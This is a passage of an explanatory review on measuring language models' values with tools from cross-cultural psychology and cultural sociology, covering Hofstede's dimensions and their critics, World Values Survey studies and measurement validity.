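# Measuring the values of language models with the tools of cultural sociology and cross-cultural psychology

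## What "machine values" means and which disciplines measure values

Researchers who study machine values want to know what a language model's answers prioritize, for example security or freedom, the family or the individual, and obedience or independence in a child. They mostly use tools that social scientists designed for people. The best known are Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which places whole countries on a few cultural dimensions such as individualism, and the World Values Survey (WVS), whose interviewers have asked national samples about religion, family, work and politics since 1981.

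A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of human writing, which produces a base model. They then train it further, largely on judgements of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. This second stage, called post-training, produces the chatbots that the public uses. Values can enter at both stages. Human writing is full of praise and blame, and far more of it comes from some countries than from others. The judgements used in post-training favour some answers over others. Many ordinary requests also have no neutral answer. If a user asks whether to report a brother's tax fraud, any answer weighs loyalty against the law, even if it is "it depends".

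Machine values are the preferences among competing goods that a model's outputs express. The term does not assume that the model holds these preferences as a person would, since a text such as a cookbook can also express preferences.

### Default, portrayal and knowledge

A researcher can use the WVS question on how important religion is in the respondent's life to measure three different things. Asking a model the question with no added instructions gives the model's default answer. Telling the model to reply as a person from Egypt, then comparing its reply with what Egyptians told the interviewers, tests how well it portrays Egyptians. Asking it to predict how Egyptians answered tests what it knows about them. The wording, answer options and human data are the same in all three cases, so the three are easy to confuse.

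Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, checked whether that is safe. They put 101 questions from the latest WVS wave to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, for thirteen combinations of language and country. Each question came in four versions: in the local language with no country named, with a note that the user comes from the country, with an instruction to answer as a person from there, and with a request to predict how such a person would answer. Let B be the model's answer to the plain English question, R its answer to one of the four versions, and H the spread of answers that people in the country gave. Then

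directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H),

where d is a distance between 0 and 1. A positive number means that the prompt brought the answer closer to the country. For GPT-5.4 the figures were −0.005 with the language alone, 0.007 with the user's country, 0.031 for the role play and 0.073 for the prediction. Gemini and Qwen climbed in the same order. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the wording hardly mattered, since all three versions that named a country came out at 0.018 or 0.019.

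These shifts are small, and GPT-5.4's predictions of the human answers were still off by 0.270. Even a perfect forecaster would be off by some amount, because the study took one answer per question and a single answer cannot match a public that disagrees. Asking Qwen the questions in the local language shifted its answers by 0.128 on average, but moved them farther from the answers of people who speak that language.

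Earlier work also found a split between portrayal and knowledge. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the odds of a biased coin and asked it to simulate flips. The model could state the odds and write out thirty flips in about the right proportion, but the probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" as the next word were badly off. Opinion questions produced the same pattern. The study measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages (0 for identical sets, 1 for sets with no overlap). GPT-4's stated percentages for a group had an error of 0.229. Its next-word probabilities had an error of 0.550, which is worse than the 0.363 that would result from giving every option an equal share.

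The gap seen in GPT-4 persists in newer models. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and the more recent OLMo-3.1-32B, simulate the populations of the WVS. On 37% of the questions, the option a model rated most common in a group was not the one it picked when answering for that group. They also found that high similarity scores can be misleading. When they ranked 66 countries and regions by closeness to OLMo's stated percentages, with no country in the prompt, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread nearly evenly over the options. A model that hedges also produces flat percentages, and two flat distributions are close to each other regardless of the subject.

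Results also depend heavily on whether a model has been post-trained. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 American survey. The post-trained version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo was better than the base version at predicting a group's percentages (an error of 0.185 against 0.223) but much worse at role-playing its members (0.427 against 0.274). In role play, the post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. However, the base model's error of 0.274 is no better than an even spread over the options would have scored, although the base models did beat the even spread on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Nobody outside the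 companies can repeat the comparison on the strongest models, because their base versions have not been released.

So a model can predict a population's answers well, caricature that population in role play, and answer quite differently when nobody mentions a country. The claim that language models have Western values is mainly about these default answers. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists several studies from 2023 and 2024 that found models' answers to be close to those of people in the United States or other Western countries. A model's accurate forecast of Egyptian opinion would neither confirm nor refute those findings.

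### What each discipline takes culture to be

Cross-cultural psychologists compare minds and behaviour across societies, mostly with standard questionnaires, and treat culture chiefly as the values that members of a society share. Comparative survey researchers, including the WVS teams, use much the same idea. If values are shared and people can report them, researchers can score a country by averaging the answers of a sample of respondents. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, call this framing "culture-as-preference". They think it makes groups look more coherent and sharply bounded than they are, but they acknowledge that it is attractive because surveys allow comparison across many populations and models at once.

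Cultural sociologists study shared meaning. In *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, Nelson and Einhorn describe culture as the meanings, categories and taken-for-granted assumptions that people share and use to make sense of the world and act together. Ann Swidler, a sociologist whose work they draw on, compared culture to a tool kit: people have more stories, habits and justifications than they need at any one time, and they use different ones in different situations. On this view, two groups may endorse the same values and still differ in culture, because they justify themselves differently or disagree about what is respectable and what is vulgar.

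Anthropologists rely even less on questionnaires. They spend long periods among the people they study and interpret what those people do in context. Clifford Geertz, whom AlKhamissi and colleagues take as the representative of this approach, described culture as "webs of significance" and called for thick description, an account of what an act means to those involved. Later anthropologists doubted that culture exists ready-made for an observer to find, and argued that writing about it partly creates it.

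Suppose two people both tick "very important" for religion on a survey. One prays every morning, while the other never prays but votes for a party that promises to defend the faith. A country average treats their answers as the same. A sociologist would want to know when each of them brings religion up, and against whom. An anthropologist would probably want to spend time with them. A survey researcher could fairly reply that nobody has yet compared sixty-six societies by living in all of them, and that comparing them requires common questions.

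Social scientists also disagree with computer scientists, sometimes about how to interpret the same findings. Nelson and Einhorn give the example of word2vec, a Google program that represented words as points in a space and placed words used in similar contexts close together. It put "homemaker", "nurse" and "librarian" near "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" near "he". Computer scientists saw these associations as a bias and tried to remove it, while sociologists had long wanted to measure such associations and saw the program as a way to do so. This worked best when researchers trained a model on texts from one period or community, because they then knew whose associations they were measuring. Current language models are trained on a mixture of writing from many sources, and Nelson and Einhorn doubt that their outputs belong to any recognisable social position. If they are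 right, finding that a model's default answers are close to those of people in the United States does not show that the model has an American point of view.

### Items, scales and what a score is worth

Three flatmates have a room to let and want to know how tidy the applicants are. They write five questions, one of which is "How often do you wash up on the day you cook?", with five options from never to always. Each question with its options is an item. The five items, with a rule for adding up the answers, form a scale. Tidiness is a latent variable, which means the flatmates cannot observe it directly. They infer it from the answers, assuming that tidy people will tend to give tidy answers to all five questions.

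A test is unreliable if an applicant scores 22 on Monday and 11 on Thursday with no change of habits in between, or scores 22 on the original items and 11 when the same items are reworded. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) uses the psychologists' names for the two checks, test-retest reliability and parallel-forms reliability. It adds internal consistency, the degree to which answers to the items of one scale correlate with one another.

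But applicants want the room, so they may all report spotless habits, whatever the day or the wording of the questions. The scale would then be very reliable, but it would measure eagerness to please. Whether it measures tidiness is a question of construct validity, which Lin defines as the accumulated evidence for a particular interpretation of the scores. The flatmates could collect such evidence by visiting the applicants' current kitchens.

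Lin argues that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the questionnaire itself, so a scale that works on people does not stay valid merely because a language model can fill it in plausibly. Lin also cites a stricter condition from measurement theory, that the attribute must exist in whatever is being measured and changes in it must cause changes in the score. A model will answer the item about washing up even though it has no kitchen. Items about values are more reasonable because a model's advice to users does favour some values over others, but researchers still have to show that its answers correspond to those preferences.

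### Four levels between an idea and a number

Political scientists have long disagreed about scores for things like democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) sort these disagreements by the level at which they arise, and they distinguish four levels. The background concept is all the meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit version, which a researcher chooses and defends. An indicator is any procedure that turns cases into scores, from a single item to a complicated index. The fourth level is the scores themselves.

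A critic could object in two ways to an index that gave Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. The critic may think that the index misjudges Mexico by its own definition of democracy, or that the definition omits something essential, such as economic equality. More facts about Mexico can settle only the first objection, and Adcock and Collier reserve the word "validity" for disputes of that kind.

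Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge people who evaluate generative AI to use this scheme. They use the term "measurement instruments" for what Adcock and Collier call indicators. In their version, researchers systematize a concept, operationalize it as an instrument, apply the instrument, and interrogate the results. They observe that machine learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Their example is StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes. The designers of both tests defined "stereotype" only loosely, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

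| Level | Democracy | Culture, in an evaluation that borrows a national-values questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by democracy | Everything people mean by culture |
| Systematized concept | For example, government by free elections | Values that members of a nation share and that differ between nations |
| Instrument | A guide for rating elections and parties | Survey items and a formula that combines the answers |
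| Score | 5 out of 10 for a country | A number for a model, set beside numbers for countries |

Engineers borrow mostly from the lower half of this table. To measure a model's culture, they take over the items, usually the formula, and often the published country scores for comparison. They also take on a systematized concept that someone else chose, for other purposes, from the meanings reviewed above, and they may never have weighed it against the sociologist's or the anthropologist's. Nor was that concept systematized with a language model as the respondent. A questionnaire cannot settle what individualism would consist of in a program that talks to millions of people, which is a question for the second level.

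Survey researchers face a milder form of this problem. Adcock and Collier describe a study of political participation in five countries that counted party membership in four of them but campaign work in the United States, where membership has a different form and meaning. The researchers changed the instrument to keep measuring the same concept. People who borrow a questionnaire tend to keep the instrument even if it then measures a different concept. Statisticians check for this problem by testing measurement invariance, which is whether items keep the same relation to a latent variable across groups. Wallach and colleagues explicitly warn against naively transferring instruments designed for humans.

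They also answer several objections they have met in conversation, including the objection that current tests are flawed but more or less work and everybody uses them. They reply that "more or less" is no longer good enough for widely used systems. They support this argument with examples rather than an experiment, and they do not promise that better measurement will lead to better systems. The scheme reliably shows where a disagreement lies, which is useful in a field where people may object to a country score because of the arithmetic or because of the idea of national culture.

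### Ranking models and explaining societies

Some of the haste in measuring models' values is legitimate, because developers need benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed test that lets developers rank models cheaply, repeat the ranking with every release and see whether a change helped. It should run without human labour and produce a number. Social scientists want a measure that helps explain why religious practice fell in one country and held in another, or why people of different classes defend the same policy in different terms. A cheap, repeatable score is useless for that purpose if nobody can tell what it measures.

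Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, objects to reducing values to a single number. Her examples include a chart in which OpenAI collapsed many people's differing preferences between answers into one "win rate", and another in which Anthropic merged helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy figure. She wants evaluators to describe the spread of values that a model expresses before anyone decides what it ought to express. Lin is more accommodating and requires more evidence for stronger claims. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts needs accuracy and reliability. One who describes the model's own values also needs evidence of construct validity. One who uses the model as a stand-in for a population must also show that it reproduces that population's answers, even when the form of the prompt changes.

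Ranking models by their values has another problem, which more reliable measurement would not solve. Everyone agrees that a higher score on a mathematics test is better, but giving answers closer to those of Egyptians or the Dutch is not a merit in itself. Wedgwood and colleagues decline to say when a model should move towards a country's answers at all. Anyone who ranks models by this closeness has already assumed that closer is better.

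## How Hofstede built his cultural dimensions and what critics dispute

Geert Hofstede's country scores, which researchers can compare with a language model's answers, come from surveys that IBM ran for personnel management. Hofstede founded the personnel research department of IBM Europe in 1965. Between 1967 and 1973, IBM surveyed its employees around the world in two rounds, with questions about what they wanted from a job and how their managers behaved, among other things. It collected about 116,000 questionnaires, or 117,000 according to Hofstede's website. Hofstede saw that the answers to some questions differed between countries in much the same way in both rounds. He took leave from IBM from 1971 to 1973 to study these differences and published the results in *Culture's Consequences* in 1980.

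### From questionnaires to dimensions

Psychologists usually look for patterns among individuals, such as whether people who want a challenging job also want time to themselves. Hofstede recalls in *The concept of culture* that he started this way because he had trained as a psychologist, and that he struggled for a long time. He made progress once he treated each country as a single respondent.

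Hofstede kept only the questions whose country differences stayed stable between the two survey rounds. He matched occupations, so that he was not comparing technicians in one country with sales staff in another, and then averaged the answers in each of 40 countries. People in some countries call nearly every work goal important, a habit psychologists call acquiescence, so he corrected for this by looking at which goals people in a country rated above others.

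Hofstede then applied factor analysis to the country averages. This statistical technique finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together and replaces each group with one score. For instance, in countries where employees cared a lot about personal time, they also tended to care about freedom in the job and to care less about training. He interpreted this pattern as individualism. Because the analysis used country averages, it had 40 cases, regardless of how many employees had filled in the questionnaire.

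The factor analysis of work goals produced only individualism and masculinity. Hofstede built power distance and uncertainty avoidance from questions he chose partly on theoretical grounds. One of the three items in the power distance index asked how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) report in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* that the original items were consistent with one another across countries. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for the six items on individualism. Fujita (2002) notes in *The Reproduction of Hofstede Model* that Hofstede did not print the exact formulas for individualism and masculinity, so other researchers could not simply recalculate those scores. Fujita had to reconstruct the formulas.

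Hofstede added the other two dimensions later, from different data. In the 1980s Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, and his colleagues gave a Chinese-designed questionnaire to students in 23 countries. The results contained a pattern that the IBM questions had not captured, and Hofstede adopted it as long-term orientation. He added indulgence in 2010, based on the Bulgarian researcher Michael Minkov's analysis of the WVS, which also supplied long-term orientation scores for 93 countries.

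| Dimension | What a high score means | Examples of Hofstede's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people accept and expect an unequal distribution of power | Guatemala 95, Austria 11 |
| Individualism | People are expected to look after themselves and their immediate families only | United States 91, Malaysia 26 |
| Masculinity | Society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material success to cooperation and care for the weak | Japan 95, Sweden 5 |
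| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel uncomfortable with uncertain and ambiguous situations | Belgium 94, Denmark 23 |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future | South Korea 100; low in English-speaking countries |
| Indulgence | Society lets people freely satisfy their desires for enjoyment and fun | High in Latin America; low in Eastern Europe |

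The consultancy Hofstede Insights, which publishes the scores, has since renamed masculinity "motivation towards achievement and success", so the same dimension can appear under either name. The scores are relative, so Austria's power distance score of 11 places it below other countries but doesn't measure how much inequality an Austrian would accept. Anyone who uses all six dimensions is also combining data from IBM employees, students and national samples, who answered different questions in different decades.

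### Why a dimension between countries need not exist between people

Suppose nine people, three in each of three countries, rate the importance of free time and of interesting work from 1 to 9. The first number in each pair is the rating for free time, and the second is the rating for interesting work.

| Country | First person | Second person | Third person | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
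| A | 1, 7 | 4, 4 | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |
| B | 2, 8 | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |
| C | 3, 9 | 6, 6 | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

The country averages rise together, from 4 and 4 to 6 and 6, so the correlation between the two goals across countries is +1, the highest possible. Inside each country the correlation is −1, because everyone who cares more about free time cares less about interesting work. Both patterns could easily be real. People in a rich country may want more of both, even though each person still has to choose between an interesting job and free evenings.

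If a researcher pools all nine people and ignores their countries, the correlation is −0.8. The researcher would conclude that the two goals are opposites and would never put them on the same scale. Anyone who looks for country differences by correlating individuals can make a similar mistake, because the differences between people in the same country outweigh the differences between countries.

Suppose Hofstede's method groups the two items, and the index is their sum. Everyone in A scores 8, everyone in B 10 and everyone in C 12. The index separates the countries perfectly, but it cannot distinguish people within a country, since someone in A who cares mostly about free time gets the same score as someone there who cares mostly about work.

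The ecological fallacy is to overlook this and infer from the averages that a person who values free time will also value interesting work. In the example, that inference would be wrong for any two people from the same country. Hofstede deliberately analysed countries, but many people who use his scores apply them to individuals. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) discusses a commentary by two other researchers, Brewer and Venaik, who found this misuse widespread in research, teaching and training. The paper also describes a stronger form of the fallacy, in which people treat a country's score as the cause of what individuals there do. Hofstede seems to have shared some of this concern, since he wrote that "at times my supporters worry me more than my critics".

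The fallacy matters for language models because when a model fills in the questionnaire once, its answers are comparable to those of one of the nine people, and not obviously to a country average.

### One company's staff as a sample of nations

Brendan McSweeney, a British accounting scholar, published the best-known attack on the IBM study in 2002, calling it "a triumph of faith" and "a failure of analysis" in the article's title. One of his objections is that the employees of a single company cannot represent whole nations. Gerlach and Eriksson note that most of the IBM employees were well-paid, highly educated white-collar workers, and that most were men.

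Some of the national samples were also very small. Hofstede explained in a later exchange that his score for the Arab countries is based on 79 employees of the American company he studied in the first round and 62 in the second, from seven countries that include Egypt, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. He left these countries out of the 1980 book because each had too few respondents, and later pooled them into one region, which ranked seventh of 53 on power distance.

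In *Dimensions do not exist* (2002), Hofstede replied that he had measured only the differences between national cultures, not the cultures themselves. He argued that any set of equivalent samples is enough for that purpose. If IBM's staff in every country were ten points more individualistic than their compatriots, the ten points would cancel out when he compared countries.

This works only if the gap is about the same everywhere. A job at IBM may have been ordinary for an engineer in the United States but unusual for one in Peru, so IBM may have recruited different kinds of people in the two countries. Matching occupations would not correct for that. Hofstede therefore needed evidence from outside IBM, and he had a good deal of it. While teaching at a business school in Lausanne, he gave some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked for other employers. The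 major country differences reappeared. These managers all answered in English, whereas IBM's staff had used their own languages, so translation could not have produced the differences.

Managers on a course in Switzerland are a select group too. But the 1980 book also reported about 90 significant correlations between the IBM scores and other data, including surveys of representative national samples, and the second edition in 2001 reported more than 400. Hofstede complained that McSweeney had not mentioned this evidence. It is the best part of his reply, because an accident of IBM's recruitment would be unlikely to appear in so many other sources.

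The correlations show that the scores contain information about countries, but that information may not be about values. Hofstede's validations included correlations with national income per head, and individualism is generally higher in rich countries, so a score could predict many things about a country simply because it tracks wealth. The correlations do make the objection about IBM's staff much weaker against the broad ordering of countries, but it still applies to exact scores and to countries with few respondents. A difference of a few points between two countries therefore deserves little trust.

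### One culture per nation, and culture as a cause

McSweeney also objected that treating the average of some employees as a national culture assumes the nation has a single culture that its members share. Larger samples would not have fixed this problem. If everyone shared the culture, any handful of people would do as a sample, but if they did not, the average might describe few of them or none. The average of the three people in country A, for example, would describe only the second.

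Hofstede's own figures contradict the assumption that values are uniform within a country. McSweeney (2013) quotes his finding that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the total variance in the answers. Hofstede could fairly reply that national averages can still be compared, just as men and women differ in average height although many women are taller than many men. But that does not justify describing a country's people as if they all held the same values.

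In 2002 Hofstede replied that McSweeney's criticism of averages would apply equally to the work of Shalom Schwartz, Harry Triandis and everyone else who compares countries by survey. He is right, but a reader could take this as a warning about the other surveys instead of a defence of his own. The objection about IBM's staff, at least, does not apply to surveys that use national samples, as the WVS does.

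The dispute over causes is harder to settle, partly because Hofstede's position was not entirely consistent. McSweeney accused him of making national culture the sole cause of what people do in a country, which Hofstede denied. He compared culture to force in physics, which physicists don't observe directly but infer from the movement of objects. He wrote that culture, values and dimensions are constructs that researchers should drop when they stop helping to explain and predict behaviour. He added that economic, political or institutional factors are often better explanations than culture, and that institutions and culture can influence each other.

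Elsewhere he gave culture a much larger role. *The concept of culture* says that children acquire values from their parents before the age of ten, and that national differences therefore take generations to change. In 2002 he still assumed that the dimensions had centuries-old roots. If values are so durable and also guide conduct, they are causes of conduct, whatever one calls them. The IBM surveys could not establish this durability, because the two rounds were only a few years apart and Hofstede had discarded the questions on which countries' positions changed between them. Some of the stability in his scores therefore comes from how he selected the questions.

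In *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, McSweeney (2010) examined a case that Hofstede had used in several publications to demonstrate the predictive power of his scores. McSweeney compared it with evidence from several countries and over time, and found that the scores neither explained nor predicted the outcome. One failure does not cancel hundreds of correlations, but this one is awkward because Hofstede had picked the case himself. Hofstede's reply rebuts the charge that he recognized no cause except culture. His correlations still do not show that culture is a cause, and he accepted this objection, writing that validations may reflect causes, effects, circular causation or a hidden third factor.

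### Nations equated with cultures

Rachel Baskerville, an accounting scholar who drew on anthropology, argued in 2003 that Hofstede had not studied culture. *The ecological fallacy in national culture research* summarizes her complaint as the difficulty of reducing a complex concept to a series of national numbers. Borders often divide people who share a language and customs, or enclose several peoples who do not. Differences between countries may also reflect their economies or institutions rather than their cultures.

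Hofstede had already largely conceded her point about borders. In *Culture's Consequences* he agreed that nations are not the best units for studying cultures, but thought them "better than nothing" because they are usually the only units for which researchers can get data. He also looked separately at the language groups of Belgium, Switzerland and Yugoslavia.

This practical defence is reasonable for someone who wants to compare many societies at once, but a unit is not a culture just because data exist for it. Convenience can decide what becomes a unit, as when Hofstede combined Egypt and Lebanon in the Arab region because neither had enough IBM employees to be a case alone. More correlations with outside data could not answer Baskerville's objection, because she and Hofstede disagree about what to count as culture, a question Adcock and Collier would place at the level of the systematized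 concept. Her objection still stands, but a researcher can accommodate it by calling the scores country averages and leaving open whether each country has its own culture.

### The standpoint behind the categories

Hofstede presented his dimensions as a way to compare all societies on equal terms. Ailon (2008), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this by applying the dimensions to his own book, *Culture's Consequences*, asking in effect what attitudes to power or uncertainty he displays in it. She concluded that the book has a normative viewpoint and a political subtext, and that it systematically undervalues some ways of life and overvalues others. Magala (2013), in *Cross Cultural Research*, takes as a motto her judgement that the typology "reifies a scheme of global hierarchy", meaning that it makes a ranking of societies that favours the West look like a fact about them.

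The labels make this somewhat plausible. "Uncertainty avoidance" sounds like timidity, but people in a high-scoring society could describe the same answers as respect for rules. Readers would interpret a score of 94 differently if Hofstede had chosen another name.

A defender could say that the names matter less than the groupings, which came from the respondents. Hofstede used a version of this argument against GLOBE, a rival international research programme on leadership that had expanded his five dimensions to 18. In *What did GLOBE really measure?*, Hofstede (2006) re-analysed GLOBE's published results and obtained five factors, some of which resembled his own. His subtitle contrasts "researchers' minds" with "respondents' minds". He thought GLOBE's 18 dimensions reflected distinctions its researchers had made, while the answers fell into fewer and more familiar groups.

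The argument has some force, but factor analysis can group only the questions that somebody has asked. IBM wrote its questionnaire for its own purposes, and a concern that is central to life in one society but irrelevant to personnel managers would not show up in the answers. This happened with long-term orientation, which nobody found until Bond's group used a Chinese-designed questionnaire. Hofstede deserves credit for adopting the dimension, which shows that his scheme could respond to evidence from elsewhere. The episode also confirms the part of Ailon's objection that matters most for measurement, since a different list of questions led to a different set of dimensions.

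Her broader claim about the typology's political function is an interpretation that no survey could settle. Even if she is right, the country differences could still be real, because a biased choice of questions can produce accurate average answers to those questions.

### What a label such as "power distance" leaves out

The French researcher Philippe d'Iribarne believes in national cultures but thinks Hofstede described them at the wrong level. In the 1980s he compared three plants of one French aluminium company, in France, the United States and the Netherlands, by interviewing people about how they worked together. French employees accepted marked differences of rank, but many resented a superior who told them how to practise their trade, because their own rank carried duties and honour. A power distance score would reflect the hierarchy but not the limits employees set on it.

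The same loss can happen with a single item, as with the two people who called religion very important. Two workplaces would get the same score if subordinates in one were afraid to contradict the boss because he dismisses people who argue, and subordinates in the other were afraid because contradicting an older person in public would shame both sides.

d'Iribarne (2009), in *National Cultures and Organisations in Search of a Theory*, also had to answer researchers who share his interest in meaning but reject the idea of national culture, on the ground that people in any society hold rival definitions of reality. He thinks that a theory of national culture can take this diversity into account. In *Theorising National Cultures*, d'Iribarne warns against using one word, "culture", for very different things. The culture of a particular workplace or social group is constantly being remade by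 the people in it. On his view, what compatriots share is mainly a framework for interpreting situations, and two people can use the same framework to reach opposite opinions. A French manager and a French trade unionist might disagree about every item in Hofstede's questionnaire while both arguing in terms of rank and honour.

Hofstede's general answer to critics of surveys was that surveys should not be the only way to study cultural differences. This is a reasonable answer, and it leaves room for d'Iribarne's interviews. The anthropologist Malcolm Chapman, in a review that Hofstede liked to quote, added that Hofstede drew on a great deal of knowledge from outside the questionnaire when he interpreted his results. But the scores don't include this knowledge. A researcher who downloads them can see France's position on power distance but not what a French employee would regard as an abuse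 of power. Interviews are limited too, because d'Iribarne could study only a few workplaces at a time and readers have to trust his reading of them. The objection still limits how the scores can be interpreted, since two countries with the same score may differ in how people understand authority.

### Which dimensions other researchers could find again

Many of these disputes would matter less if new studies kept finding the same dimensions. Hofstede claimed in 2002 that replications usually confirm most of them. He listed four large replications, each covering 15 to 32 countries, on national elites, employees of other organizations, airline pilots and consumers. But he added that different replications confirm different dimensions. This is a weakness, because a dimension that appears among pilots but not among consumers may depend on the sample or on the set of countries.

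Vas Taras and his co-authors published a meta-analysis of many later studies in 2012. According to Gerlach and Eriksson's summary, the replications matched Hofstede's original differences between countries fairly closely, but the match weakened somewhat over time. The match is good evidence against the view that the IBM scores merely reflected one company's peculiarities. Its weakening is harder to interpret. Countries may have changed since the 1970s, in which case a researcher who compares a new language model with the original scores is comparing it with an earlier generation. A general rise in individualism would not be enough to explain the weaker match, because the differences between countries would stay the same if they all moved by the same amount.

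Many of the replications also used questionnaires other than Hofstede's, and Hofstede revised his own several times. Gerlach and Eriksson therefore do not treat the weakening match as proof of cultural change. In their own survey of 57 countries, they found that the items for three of the dimensions in Hofstede's latest questionnaire, the VSM 2013, did not form reliable scales.

The most damaging result for the model as a whole came from Minkov, who had helped Hofstede develop the indulgence dimension and had written the VSM 2013 manual with him. Minkov and Anneli Kaasa tested the model with newly collected data and could not reproduce masculinity or uncertainty avoidance. They concluded that both were probably artefacts of the IBM data. A consultancy's Hofstede Center had helped organize the data collection, so the result is hard to attribute to hostility.

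Minkov and Kaasa proposed replacing the model with two dimensions. The first is a revised scale from individualism to collectivism. The second, which replaces long-term orientation, runs from flexibility to monumentalism, roughly a proud and unchanging sense of self. Power distance is no longer a separate dimension. Hofstede had required any additional dimension to be conceptually and statistically independent of the existing ones, and the proposal implies that power distance, one of his original four, may not meet that standard.

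These results support some of the six dimensions much better than others. The broad contrast between individualist and collectivist countries has held up best, although its scores need updating and its relation to wealth is unresolved. Power distance describes real differences but may be part of the same contrast. Masculinity and uncertainty avoidance have the weakest support, which makes them the first candidates for removal under Hofstede's own rule that researchers should give up constructs that stop being useful. Measuring how close a model is to a country by averaging over all six dimensions gives these two a third of the weight.

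## How other value surveys entered machine learning

Two of the earliest studies to apply cross-national value surveys to language models appeared in March 2022, and both used the World Values Survey (WVS). One turned survey questions into tests of a model, while the other used survey results to interpret what GPT-3 had written. Later researchers also used the Inglehart–Welzel map, Schwartz's basic values, the GLOBE project and Moral Foundations Theory.

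### Survey questions with a gap to fill

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, worked with mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, three models that could not hold a conversation. Their developers had trained them to guess missing words in text from about 100 languages. The researchers therefore rewrote survey questions as sentences with a gap. Hofstede's question about time for personal life became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ...", and the score was

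score = log P("important") − log P("unimportant"),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a word in the gap. They did this for Hofstede's 24 questions and 238 from the WVS, and had software translate the sentences into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country, such as Romanian, Vietnamese and Korean. Then they checked whether the models' scores ranked the 13 countries as the surveys did.

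The models' rankings did not match those from the surveys. Across three models, six Hofstede dimensions and eleven WVS categories, none of the 51 correlations was statistically significant. Arora and colleagues point out that 13 countries are very few for the comparison with Hofstede, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.5 would not be significant. But nine of the 18 correlations with Hofstede's scores were positive and nine were negative, which is about what chance would produce. The models' scores did not match each other either. mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, yet their country scores for individualism correlated at −0.14.

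The scores also depend on how common the two words are in each language. If Vietnamese writers rarely use the word for "unimportant", the score goes up whatever they think of home life.

*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) reused 237 of the WVS sentences to trace how a model's values shift when researchers train it further. Chat models can answer the original survey questions, so researchers no longer need sentences with gaps. As Wedgwood and colleagues' result for Qwen showed, chat models give no more support than earlier models did to the idea that a model expresses the values associated with the language it is using.

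### What GPT-3 did to the values in a text

In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), Johnson, Pistilli and colleagues asked GPT-3 to summarize texts rather than give opinions. The texts were laws, speeches and philosophical works with clear values, mostly at odds with mainstream opinion in the United States. The researchers ran the tests between July and October 2021 on an early version of GPT-3 with almost no post-training. About 93% of its training text was in English.

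One text came from Australia's firearms legislation, which makes gun ownership a privilege subject to public safety. Four of six summaries kept that priority reasonably well. One reversed it, warning that the government would confiscate all firearms and telling readers to contact their representatives. Johnson compares this with a WVS question on whether freedom or security matters more, on which 69.5% of Americans and 51.2% of Australians chose freedom.

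Summaries of other texts were worse. Six of nine lost the meaning of a passage in which Simone de Beauvoir mocks men's fantasies of conquest, and one of these contained the claim that women find nice men boring. Of twenty summaries of Angela Merkel's 2015 defence of admitting refugees, five were faithful, ten changed its values and five were irrelevant or made little sense. Only one of twelve summaries of a French government text on secularism presented secularism as a principle that unites citizens, while several others presented it as a defence against Islam.

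The revised analysis, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), by Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, argues that even a rare reversal matters in a system that many people use, and that the changes followed a pattern of American political argument. There is good evidence that GPT-3 distorted these texts, but weaker evidence that it distorted them towards American opinion. The researchers deliberately chose texts that clash with American opinion, so a garbled summary could easily look like a move towards it. GPT-3 also mangled a speech by Malcolm X, which is itself American. Some of the failures may have been failures of comprehension, since de Beauvoir was being ironic and GPT-3 wrote the summaries of Merkel in German.

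Seven of eight summaries of a United Nations convention on women's rights kept its values. Johnson and her co-authors suggest that wording negotiated by many countries is hard to distort. A treaty clause is also much easier to summarize than irony. Their second example, a UNESCO text on the environmental duties of AI developers, doesn't support the idea very well. Johnson counts its values as preserved, but several summaries praised AI as a tool against climate change and dropped the developers' obligations.

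The team re-examined the original outputs for the 2026 version and did not test a newer model. The GPT-3 model they used no longer exists, and Johnson warns against applying the findings to current systems. Her later World Values Benchmark returns to survey questions.

### Which people a model resembles

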